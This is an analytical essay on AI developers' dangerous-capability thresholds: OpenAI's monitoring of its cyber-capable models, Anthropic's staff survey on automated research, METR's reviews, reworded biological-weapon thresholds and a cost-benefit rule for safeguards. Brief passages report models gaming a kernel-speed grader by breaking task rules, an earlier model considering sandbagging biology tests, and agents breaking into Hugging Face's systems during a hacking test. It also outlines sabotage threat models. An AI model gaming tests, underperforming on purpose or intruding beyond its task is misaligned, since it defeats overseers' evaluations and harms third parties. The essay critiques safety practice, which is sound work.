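OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex to the public even though it treated the model as High. The Decoder reported that paying ChatGPT users could use it from the first day, while developers who wanted to build it into their own software had to wait. Logged-in users got its hacking-related abilities by default, under monitoring, but those who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model, and OpenAI expected this to affect only a very small share of traffic.

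The first restrictions on Astra applied to OpenAI's own staff, because the framework calls for safeguards on a Critical model while it is still in development. On August 7, the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It moved testing into isolated environments, encrypted the model's weights, and began monitoring every use in which Astra could operate software tools, with people on call to stop a task.

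OpenAI also slowed the training of its models, partly because of Astra's test results and partly because of a break-in in July. OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It held back one large training run for future versions of Astra until August 28.

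When OpenAI declared Astra Critical on September 1, it also said its safeguards were good enough for release. Most people could therefore use the model within days, but without its strongest hacking abilities. A small group of testers got those first, and a wider programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that ordinary users could at launch get help with defensive work, such as checking code for flaws, but not with creating attacks.

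OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to get around its defences, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused a wider range of requests from accounts that looked risky. OpenAI already monitored its own staff's work with Astra, and it extended this kind of monitoring to outside users. The monitoring checks Astra's reasoning and actions, and stops a task if the model appears to be doing something unauthorised.

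Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned its safeguards for Astra could slow or stop legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user might have to review an action before Astra continued. If a developer was using Astra through OpenAI's API, the task would stop.

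## What happens when tests are saturated and staff opinion decides?

OpenAI learned a lot about Astra by letting it attack real software for a day or two. Testing whether a model could do an AI researcher's job is harder, because the job goes on for months and much of it is deciding what is worth doing. Anthropic used to argue that its models couldn't do the job because they failed much shorter tasks. Once the models began to pass those tasks, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's opinions.

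A model reached the threshold, which Anthropic then called AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The company worried that such models could speed up AI progress so much that Anthropic's ways of assessing and reducing risk would no longer work. It also saw the ability as an early warning that models could do research in other fields and act for long periods without supervision.

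### Scores above the old lines

In November 2025, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the model had "roughly reached" the scores the company had set in advance for a simple rule-out. Claude Opus 4.6 took mostly the same tests three months later. Most of the results in the table are each model's best.

| Test | Line | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel, a piece of low-level code | 100 times faster | 252 times | 190 times; 427 with experimental tools |
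| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 16.5 times | 34 times |
| Building tools that help a weaker model with a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 19.5 | 22.0 |
| Forecasting, hard version (a lower error is better) | 5.3 | 5.71 | 5.86 |
| Writing a compiler, share of complex tests passed | 90% | 69% | 66% |
| A set of small research projects | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 |

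These tests were designed to rule out a capability, so a score above a threshold meant only that Anthropic had to look more closely. The tasks resemble those a junior researcher might face in a day, whereas a junior researcher's job requires coherent work over weeks. On the research projects, Opus 4.5 exceeded the threshold by 0.004. A score of 0.599 would have meant nearly the same ability, but Anthropic could still have made its simplest argument, that the model scored below the threshold.

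Some of the high scores were also suspect. In November, Anthropic dropped two versions of the kernel test because its models broke the rules of the task to get faster code, and the grader did not reject the results. Opus 4.6 still broke the rules in two kernel subtasks.

Both models failed the hard forecasting task and the complex compiler tests, although Anthropic mentions only the forecasting task as an exception for Opus 4.6. Both solved about 21 of 45 hard software problems, just short of the halfway mark that Anthropic used for a lower checkpoint, so the tests were not neatly ordered by difficulty.

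Anthropic could have given more weight to the tests on which the model fell short. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, considers many of the results still meaningful. He largely accepts that the model, which scored slightly above some cutoffs and somewhat below others, was close to the threshold but had not reached it. Anthropic instead called the tests saturated or nearly so, stopped using them to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and planned to discontinue most of them.

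### Asking the staff

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic combined the test results with a survey of 18 technical staff, most of them among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, its programming tool. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research. Anthropic then asked them whether the model could completely automate a junior researcher and how much more productive it made them.

Anthropic decided in advance that the survey would count towards ruling the threshold out if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and the median estimate of the productivity boost was below three times. Up to eight of the 18 participants could therefore have answered yes without failing the first condition. None did, although two described the model as a near-complete replacement, with meaningful caveats. The median estimate was a 100% gain, or twice the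 usual output.

With Opus 4.6, the survey became the main evidence. Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools, with a probability above 50%. (Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and keep notes.)

This time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure jobs. Heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, so their views may not represent research as a whole. But lighter users know less about what a model can do, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not resolved this trade-off.

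It also set no pass mark. Anthropic expected a model over the threshold to get many yes answers from staff across most or all of its research areas, and also planned to consider their comments. Mowshowitz asks how many yes answers would have forced Anthropic to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, and whether one would have been enough.

### Five answers that Anthropic queried

In their first answers, 11 of the 16 people thought a replacement was unlikely within three months, three thought it was likely with better tools, and two thought the model could already do it. So five of the 16 (31%) did not rule the threshold out.

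Anthropic then contacted all five who had answered yes, because several had given other answers that fit poorly with a yes. Some, for instance, doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or said that it made them only slightly more productive. According to Anthropic, each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 out of 16.

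That was not quite accurate, because one of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR, which was reviewing the evidence, that this person "was clearly answering something different". Fifteen people had therefore put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one had given no usable answer.

The larger problem is that Anthropic followed up only on the answers that implied more risk. If one of the other eleven respondents had also misread the question, imagining a stricter threshold than the real one, nobody would have found out. Checking only the yes answers can lower the number of yeses but never raise it. It would have been fairer to contact everyone, or to clarify the question and rerun the survey.

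Even a true 0 out of 16 would be less conclusive than it looks. If the participants had been a random sample of technical staff, up to 17% of all technical staff could still think the model could do the job, by the formula given earlier for zero positive answers. For the first answers, the same kind of 95% interval runs from about 11% to 59%. These percentages are not the chance that the model could actually do the job, because colleagues share information and can all be wrong together.

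Even without the follow-ups, the first answers would have comfortably met the standard Anthropic had used for Opus 4.5, though the wording of the question had changed a little. Five out of 16 is fewer than half, and the median productivity gain was again 100%. That standard was loose, so meeting it is weak evidence about the model.

The comments gave better reasons for thinking that Opus 4.6 fell short. Staff found that it lacked taste, missed the consequences of changes that no test covered, was slow to revise a plan when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. Anthropic also looked at how its staff used the model in daily programming and found that it failed a significant number of real tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

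Several people, however, thought the model had enough "raw power" for entry-level work, and that it sometimes finished a week-long task in under a day with some human guidance. They thought it lacked context and tools. The kernel test supports this view, since experimental scaffolding more than doubled the model's best result. With this scaffolding the model reached a 427-fold speedup, and Anthropic had estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert about 40 hours. Staff who answered no were therefore partly predicting how much other people would improve the tools within three months.

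Anthropic was open about much of this. The system card describes the case as "more tenuous than for any previous model", places Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone", and calls the distance to the threshold unclear. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which it published later that month under its new policy, sounds more confident. Its summary describes the model as "far from being able to fully automate" the activities needed for research and development. Both statements can be true, because fully automating research takes more than replacing a junior researcher. But someone who read only the summary would not know how close the earlier decision was.

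### What METR found

METR examined this part of the Risk Report between March and May 2026. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sorts its objections by severity. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the Risk Report's main conclusion, and a minor issue is very unlikely to change that conclusion.

| METR's objection | Severity |
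|---|---|
| The lowest answer on offer was "<50% chance" | Significant |
| Staff may judge AI's effect on their own work badly | Significant |
| AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research would be the first field at risk | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
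| The title and wording of the survey could favour a rule-out | Minor |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor |

The first objection is the most damaging. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic would have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. The result would have been the same if they had all thought the chance was one in a thousand. As METR puts it, the answers to this question are compatible with any level of risk from 0% to 50%.

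Anthropic's policy at the time required ruling out that the model was over the threshold, but a survey like this could only show that staff did not expect it to be. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism more bluntly, arguing that a 10% chance should have been enough to treat the model as over the threshold. He also doubts that many staff would think the first model to cross the threshold had probably done so.

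METR assessed the wording from the survey form, which Anthropic shared privately. The form, titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", began with a statement that staff answers would be one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". An employee who read this would have known that a yes could affect the release, and might have taken the table's label as a hint about the expected answer. METR thought it reasonable to mention the survey's purpose and had no evidence that the wording changed anyone's mind.

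METR was similarly cautious about the follow-up conversations. People may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form, but METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. However, it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

Running controlled trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity made METR sceptical of what people report about AI and their own work. METR especially doubted that staff could guess the best performance anyone might get from a model they had barely used. Anthropic probably made this problem worse by surveying fewer heavy users, even if that made the sample more representative.

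The objection about speed applies to the threshold as much as to the survey. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans only chose the direction, AI progress could become much faster without any researcher being fully replaced. Even a perfect survey about replacing junior staff could miss this speedup.

### The right answer for the wrong reasons

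METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence.

Anthropic had privately given METR some further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes and results from monitoring the pace of Anthropic's own research. METR found this useful but not enough. It relied substantially on its own tests of Claude models and on the fact that the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

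That is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but most of it was unavailable to Anthropic in February because it came from months of public use after the release. METR's agreement makes it more likely that the decision was correct, but does little to show that Anthropic had sufficient grounds for it at the time. A method that correctly judges one model to be below the threshold might give the same answer for a model above it.

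METR also did not endorse every step of the argument. It agreed that Opus 4.6 was not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research, but it was uncertain whether this was enough to call the risk low, because progress could speed up without full automation.

### The terms of the review

Anthropic gave a small METR team a private document with the survey questions, details of the follow-ups and an internal review of the report. The team could discuss these with Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14 and two finished versions on April 27.

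The original version assesses the report as Anthropic had written it. The updated version assumes that Anthropic will disclose the missing answer and state that the survey asked only about "modest" improvements in scaffolding, so it omits METR's objections on those two points. METR (2026) published both versions on May 8 and recommended that readers use the original.

Anthropic and METR had a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked the reviews before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. METR could have indicated any redactions, but Anthropic made none. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. METR wants to limit future checks to redactions.

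A company that can veto a review has some influence over it even if it never uses the veto, since the reviewer has a reason to avoid provoking the company. Here the influence does not seem to have been strong, given that METR published a finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was doing a review, so if Anthropic had blocked publication, outsiders could have noticed that the review never appeared.

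METR did not assess the sections on chemical and biological weapons, or whether Anthropic was right to leave its private evidence out of the public report.

### Writing the safety case anyway

Before the survey on Opus 4.6, Anthropic had announced a second response to the weakness of its tests. In the system card for Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, which would let it comply with its policy "without making difficult calls about edge cases".

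This works because the policy at the time required two things for a model over the AI R&D-4 threshold, ASL-3 security and the written argument, mentioned earlier, about the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 security. If Anthropic also wrote the argument, it would have met the threshold's requirements whether or not the model had crossed it, and an error in the staff survey would have had much smaller consequences.

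Anthropic compared its handling of Claude Opus 4.6 with its decision on Claude Opus 4, when it applied ASL-3 without finding that the model needed it. For Opus 4.6, however, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It still did the extra work because it considered such assessments more subjective than it would like and did not want to depend on one.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* considers whether a model that a company uses heavily might tamper with that company's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. A model might do this by hiding weaknesses in code, for example, or by corrupting the data that trains its successors. The argument has four main parts:

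- Anthropic's current training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
- Its tests and its monitoring of the model in use found no sign of such goals.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
- Limits on its ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans would make serious harm very difficult under Anthropic's monitoring.

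Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with that conclusion but considered some of the supporting claims weak. It again relied partly on events since the release.

Two of the four parts depend on what the model cannot do, so Anthropic still had to judge the model's capabilities, but writing the report made those judgments easier. Whether a model can deceive a team of investigators and defeat several kinds of monitoring is a narrower question than whether it can do a researcher's whole job, and Anthropic can support its answer with evidence about the model's behaviour and the company's safeguards.

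The report also leaves out harm in which people's intentions play a central role. Anthropic's Risk Report, however, warns that automated research could upset the balance of power between and within countries even if humans controlled the AI throughout. Evidence that Opus 4.6 would not sabotage anyone does not reduce that risk, so it still mattered whether the model could automate research.

A sabotage report also would not have been enough for the next threshold, AI R&D-5, which concerned a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The policy called for at least ASL-4 security there, intended to protect the model weights from state-level attackers. Anthropic had not worked out its other safeguards for that level in detail.

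Critics thought Anthropic should have done more. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the reliance on a survey totally against the spirit of the original policy. He thought Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to halt development for a time. The policy in force in February 2026 was less strict. If Anthropic had treated Opus 4.6 as over the threshold, it would have needed the ASL-3 security, which it had at release, and the written argument, which it published shortly afterwards. At least under those later rules, Barnett's criticism of the evidence is stronger than his conclusion about a halt.

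### Mythos Preview and later models

By the time METR published its review, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Neither the Risk Report's conclusions nor METR's applied to it. On the kernel test, the new model reached a 399-fold speedup, compared with 190-fold for Opus 4.6 with the standard scaffolding, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, an unofficial online summary. The test could still show which model was better, but both scores were far above the line of 100, so neither could help rule out that a model had reached the threshold.

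In February, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic could not responsibly release a model worthy of the name Opus 5 without meeting the ASL-4 rules for autonomy. Anthropic replaced its policy later that month, so those rules no longer applied when it released Opus 5 and then Opus 5.5. Under the new policy, Anthropic had to judge how much AI progress had accelerated, instead of whether a model could replace one of its junior researchers.

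Anthropic's confidence had fallen by the summer. The summary of its February Risk Report rated the risk from automated research "very low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the next edition, describes the new rating as "low", held with noticeably less conviction because Anthropic's best task-based tests were saturated. METR's view had shifted too. In the spring it agreed that Opus 4.6 was not very close to full automation, but in August it found it plausible that the latest models had crossed the reworded threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that the August edition covered events only up to July 15, a month before publication, which he considers a long delay at the current pace.

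In the meantime, METR had recommended that future surveys use neutral wording and either offer an answer such as "<1% chance" or let people give any percentage. It also wanted more participants and a clearer account of how long they had used the model and with what access. It asked Anthropic to publish evidence that might give earlier warning, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency or AI research spending.

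Anthropic made the most progress on early warning. Its August estimate of how much AI progress had accelerated is close to the kind of evidence METR had in mind. But METR's advice may not have prompted it, since Anthropic had already shared some results in the spring from monitoring the pace of its research, and the reworded threshold required such an estimate. It is less clear whether Anthropic changed the staff survey. Adding a lower option would have taken almost no effort, and it would have let Anthropic distinguish staff who thought reaching the threshold was very unlikely from those who thought it only slightly less likely than not.

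## Can changing a threshold's definition settle a close result?

A developer can change its conclusion by redefining the threshold, even if its tests and scores stay the same. In the earlier hacking example, 12 successes in 30 runs were inconclusive because the 50% threshold lay inside the confidence interval, which ended at 59%. If the developer raised the threshold to 65%, the same 12 successes would show that the model was below it. The conclusion would change from "cannot rule out" to "not reached" without any new evidence about the model.

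A company may have good reason to change a threshold's definition, for example if the first one was vague or described an ability that turned out not to be very dangerous. But someone who reads only the new conclusion can't tell whether the evidence improved or the threshold moved. Anthropic reworded two of its thresholds between April and July 2026, and both became harder to reach in at least one important way.

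### The automated AI research threshold

Under the new policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, one sign that a model had crossed this threshold was that AI had compressed two years of earlier progress into one. In April, Anthropic noted that readers could take this to mean either that AI systems were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified the first meaning. That standard is probably harder to reach, because doubling researchers' output does not necessarily double the rate of progress. In the staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, the median participant reported producing twice as much with the model, so it would have been right at a productivity threshold, at least by its users' own estimates.

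Anthropic reworded the threshold again on July 8. The April wording required progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The July wording also requires it to be twice the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.

Suppose, hypothetically, that AI systems now improve by 12 points a year, that they would improve by 5 without AI's help, and that their fastest earlier rate was 8. Progress is then 2.4 times the rate expected without AI's help but only 1.5 times the fastest earlier rate, so it meets the April definition but not the July one.

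Anthropic said it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress may stay at a steady rate. That is a sensible distinction, and Anthropic was open about changing the threshold and about how hard it had been to define. But the change took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report, for which METR reportedly calculated a factor of 1.97. If that factor compares current progress with the fastest earlier rate, the April definition could have produced a higher factor, perhaps above two.

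### Two definitions of CB-2

Anthropic went further with CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, by changing the kind of help that counts. The new definition took effect on May 26, 2026, in version 3.3 of the policy, and remained in version 3.4.

| | Old definition (version 3.1) | New definition (version 3.3) |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps | Takes the place of the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier |
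| Who uses it | Threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs |
| Which work counts | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Designing and deploying an agent from start to finish |
| Compared with | Not specified | Having to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, with only the AI models of 2023 |
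| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic says the new definition tracks the threat better. Judging by the wording, the reason seems to be that the danger rises sharply once a model can take the place of a rare expert. A well-funded team with several biologists can already search the literature, write code and plan experiments. A model that speeds up this work helps the team significantly, but the team may still fail because it lacks one of the few people who know how to make a new agent work. The old definition also didn't explain "significantly", and almost any good research assistant might significantly help a team of experts.

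Critics object that the new definition raises the bar, since a model can help experts long before it can replace them. They are mostly right, although two of the changes lower it. The new definition includes less severe catastrophes, and it assumes a team with more money and training, which can achieve more with the same model. Those two changes probably make little practical difference. No existing test can distinguish a model that would help cause another COVID-19 from one that would help cause something far worse, but human trials can begin to distinguish helping an expert from replacing one.

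The rewording affected which models would need the safeguards that Anthropic plans for models over the threshold, but Anthropic did not change the safeguards themselves.

### The dispute over Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic wrote on its policy page that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold. Two days after the change, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, it instead called the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold" and argued that its past reasons for placing models below the old threshold would also apply to the new one.

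Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the change was only a clarification, because any model below the old threshold would also be below a higher one. To show that the threshold had not moved, Anthropic would have to argue that every model below the new threshold is also below the old one.

Anthropic cleared Opus 4.8 mainly by arguing that it was no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, not by rewording the threshold. The company had already placed Mythos Preview below CB-2 under the old definition, using expert testers and human trials. It ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8, so its conclusion depends heavily on that comparison being correct.

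| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1, start to finish | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2, start to finish | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | 47.0% | 57.4% |
| Pathogens for which a design escaped DNA-order screening | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| RNA design, median score | 6.84 | 8.98 |
| RNA prediction, all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| RNA prediction, top sequences only | −0.029 | 0.214 |
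| Predicting which altered virus shells will package, by reasoning alone | 0.798 | 0.837 |

Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two measures. On the screening test, Anthropic believes its grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach taken by Mythos Preview. In the RNA task, a model studies a small set of measurements and predicts how well other sequences will function. Opus 4.8 ranked the full set slightly better, so Anthropic added a measure covering only the top 5%, on which Opus 4.8 did much worse.

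The new measure makes sense because a laboratory would make only the most promising sequences. But Anthropic seems to have added it after seeing that Opus 4.8 did better on the original measure, which raises the same concern as redefining a threshold. The rest of the evidence supports Anthropic's comparison. On nine general tests of life-science ability, Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on one, tied on another, and did slightly to moderately worse on seven.

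Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview, which it repeated for Opus 4.8, is the weaker point. Anthropic considered the model's help limited for groups that could not already develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up groups with existing expertise.

Under the old definition, that uncertainty was central, because expert-backed teams were Anthropic's own example of a threat actor. A strict reader could have concluded "cannot rule out" for both models. Anthropic could reply that the old definition also required damage far beyond COVID-19, and that nobody had shown either model would bring experts closer to causing it. The uncertainty matters much less under the new definition, because speeding up experts' work is not enough to meet it, so the same evidence better supports "not reached".

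### The finding on Claude Mythos 5

The new definition mattered more on June 9, when Anthropic published its findings on Claude Mythos 5. Only vetted partners could use this model, while the public got Claude Fable 5, the same model with additional safeguards. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged the model to be below CB-2, but acknowledged that this was much less clear than for previous models.

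Anthropic's main reason was that Mythos 5 was weak at generating ideas for open-ended problems and recovering from critical errors, so it could not substitute for most forms of world-class expertise. But Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. It also thought the model might now be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

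Part of the evidence came from small trials with people:

- Five teams of three worked on a catastrophic biological scenario. Each had a biologist with a PhD, an operational expert and a skilled user of AI.
- Ten chemists with PhDs worked alone on a new chemical agent, seven with the model and three with only the internet.
- Six biologists with PhDs, paired with AI experts, spent 16 hours on a beneficial problem that required a new approach. The aim was to find out whether such teams could match world-leading specialists.

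In the last of these trials, the generalists with Mythos 5 reportedly did better than teams of specialists. That is direct evidence of substitution, though for only one harmless task and a few people. The chemistry trial was so small that it could detect only a very large effect. Seven chemists had the model and three did not, so there are 21 ways to pair one chemist from each group. A standard one-sided rank test would give a significant result at the 5% level only if the chemist with the model scored higher in at least 19 of those pairs.

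For the expert testing and the two weapons trials, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model without safety training. It expected this version and the final model to have similar dangerous abilities but did not compare them directly. The earlier version also considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic did not think this affected its conclusions, but any underperformance would have made the model look less capable than it was.

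Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 comes very close to the old definition of CB-2, which covered models that could "significantly help threat actors". The definition's example was teams with moderate resources, but a model that significantly helps rich expert teams would probably also help somewhat poorer ones. Only the scale of harm could clearly have kept Mythos 5 below the old threshold, and Anthropic did not give that as a reason for clearing the model. It is hard to see how Anthropic could have ruled out the old threshold, though it had a reasonable argument that Mythos 5 did not reach the new one.

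There is no public evidence that Anthropic changed the definition to clear Mythos 5. But it made the change two weeks before the release, when it had probably already begun testing the model. Similarly, it had narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Publishing a conclusion under each definition would have taken little extra work and answered the suspicion raised by the timing.

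### What the finding changed

Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 had reached CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, so it treated the model as if it had. It was also uncertain about CB-2, but concluded that the model had not reached that threshold. Anthropic did not explain why it handled doubt differently for the two thresholds. One possible reason is that it already had the safeguards for CB-1, so treating the model as over that threshold required little new work.

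Anthropic added safeguards for novel weapons even though it had not concluded that Mythos 5 was over the CB-2 threshold. New classifiers restrict the use of Fable 5 for advanced biology research, and in Anthropic's apps they send such requests to a weaker Claude Opus model. Vetted users with beneficial projects can get access to the biological abilities of Mythos 5. These measures resemble Anthropic's existing plan for a model that reaches CB-2. Most users would therefore have noticed little difference if Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5 was over the threshold.

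The finding mattered more for security. Anthropic thought a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Once a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic must also discuss, where relevant, whether it meets the matching industry-wide recommendation, which for CB-2 includes security against well-resourced attackers. If Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2, it would probably have had to report that its security fell short of this recommendation.

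### One missing step

One critic of the Mythos 5 decision argues that defining a threshold by a complete weapon makes developers more likely to conclude that a model has not crossed it, even when they act in good faith. Nobody can ethically test whether a model would help someone build and release a real biological weapon, so every test covers only part of the process. A developer needs evidence about nearly all of that process to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but can conclude that it has not after finding one part that the model does badly.

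The new definition of CB-2 lists four stages: designing an agent, verifying that it works, formulating it and dispersing it. Suppose that, for each stage, staff are 80% confident that a model could replace a specialist. If the four judgments are independent, the chance that the model could do so at every stage is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Staff would then conclude that the model was probably below the threshold, even though they expected it to succeed at each stage considered alone. In practice, a model that is good at one stage is more likely to be good at the others, so the chance would be between 41% and 80%.

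This isn't necessarily a bias. If a weapon can't work without a certain step, and neither the model nor its users can supply that step, the danger is low and "not crossed" is the right answer. But users can often supply some of the steps themselves. For example, a team with specialists for three of the four stages needs the model only for the fourth.

The new definition arguably allows a model to reach CB-2 by replacing a single scarce expert, if that expert was all the team lacked. It describes work that would otherwise require recruiting "one" of the world's leading specialists, and it includes the four stages only "as relevant". Anthropic used a more demanding reading for Mythos 5. It omitted "as relevant" when it summarised the threshold, and it cleared the model because the model could not replace "most forms" of world-class expertise. Anthropic had also said that Mythos 5 might be able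 to replace experts in a few areas, so the less demanding reading could have led to the opposite conclusion.

### Would warning levels help?

The same critic proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 but adding warning levels between them. Each level would concern a particular obstacle to making a weapon and would depend on something a developer can measure, such as how much faster a team finishes a task with the model or how often people have to correct the model's work. The developer would decide in advance which results call for more safeguards. Partial evidence would then count in favour of adding them, and the developer would have to justify not doing so.

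Anthropic has said in its policy since April that it may make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated AI research, with less demanding safeguards, but version 3.4 still contained none. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, described earlier, already work roughly this way.

Warning levels would not prevent close results. Suppose a developer sets one at the point where teams with the model finish a design task in half the time taken by teams without it. In a small trial, teams with the model take 55% as long, with a 95% interval from 35% to 85%. The interval includes 50%, so the result is inconclusive, as a similarly close result would be for a more distant threshold.

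Extra levels would also put more models near a threshold. For example, if developers could measure dangerous capability on a scale from 0 to 100, with an error of 5 points either way, a single threshold at 50 would leave doubt about models that score between 45 and 55, which is 10% of the scale. Four thresholds, at 20, 40, 60 and 80, would leave doubt across 40% of the scale. The developer would make about four times as many mistakes, but each would be a quarter of the size, because each threshold would trigger only a quarter of the safeguards. That is an improvement if one big mistake does more harm than several small ones, as seems likely when the harm is a catastrophe.

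A measurable trigger would not remove the need for judgment either. Anthropic's tiered threshold for harmful manipulation associates a range of test scores with Tier 2. In September, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored within that range when testers had it run influence campaigns. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and the targets were simulated people. Those are fair reasons to doubt a score, but a developer could find similar reasons to doubt almost any trigger. It could also reword a warning level as easily as Anthropic reworded CB-2.

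The proposal would help most in deciding what a developer must do when the evidence is partial. Anthropic chose to add biology safeguards to Fable 5, but its plan for CB-2 did not require them for a model below that threshold. If Anthropic had set a warning level at a material increase in an expert team's chances of success, its finding about Mythos 5 would have made those safeguards mandatory.

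## When is caution worth its cost?

When Anthropic added biology safeguards to Fable 5, it accepted a definite drawback to avoid a harm that might never have happened. Every precautionary designation involves this tradeoff. The main argument for caution is that wrongly treating a safe model as dangerous does much less harm than the opposite mistake. Some users get worse answers until the developer relaxes the safeguards, whereas treating a dangerous model as safe may allow someone to use it to start an epidemic, or to steal weights that the developer can never recall.

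On its own, this argument would justify almost any safeguard for almost any model, because a little doubt always remains. A developer also needs to know how much doubt is enough to justify a safeguard.

### The decision rule

One answer is to add safeguards when

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the model has reached the threshold, H is the harm that the safeguards would avert if it has, and C is their cost. The developer should therefore act whenever p is above C/H.

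Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safeguards cost 1 unit. A model over the threshold would create a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that does 100,000 units of harm, and the safeguards would prevent half of such catastrophes. If the model is over the threshold, the safeguards would therefore avert 50 units of harm on average, so the developer should add them if p, the probability that the model is over the threshold, is above 2%. Even if staff are 90% confident that the model is below the threshold, the safeguards would avert 5 units of harm on average, at a cost of 1.

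The answer changes a lot if the safeguards work badly or cost more.

| Case | Cost | Harm averted if the threshold is reached | Add safeguards if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Safeguards prevent a tenth of catastrophes, not half | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Safeguards cost five times as much | 5 | 50 | 10% |
| Both | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Safeguards prevent a tenth and cost 20 times as much | 20 | 10 | Never |

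Nobody has good figures for H. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the 2% in the first row would become 20%. Someone who assumes a large enough harm can justify any safeguard, since no test could push p below one in a million. The cost can also be large, for instance if safeguards delay a medicine. The rule is still useful because it separates disagreements about the model from disagreements about the stakes. Two people who both put p at 10% may disagree about the safeguards only because they disagree about H.

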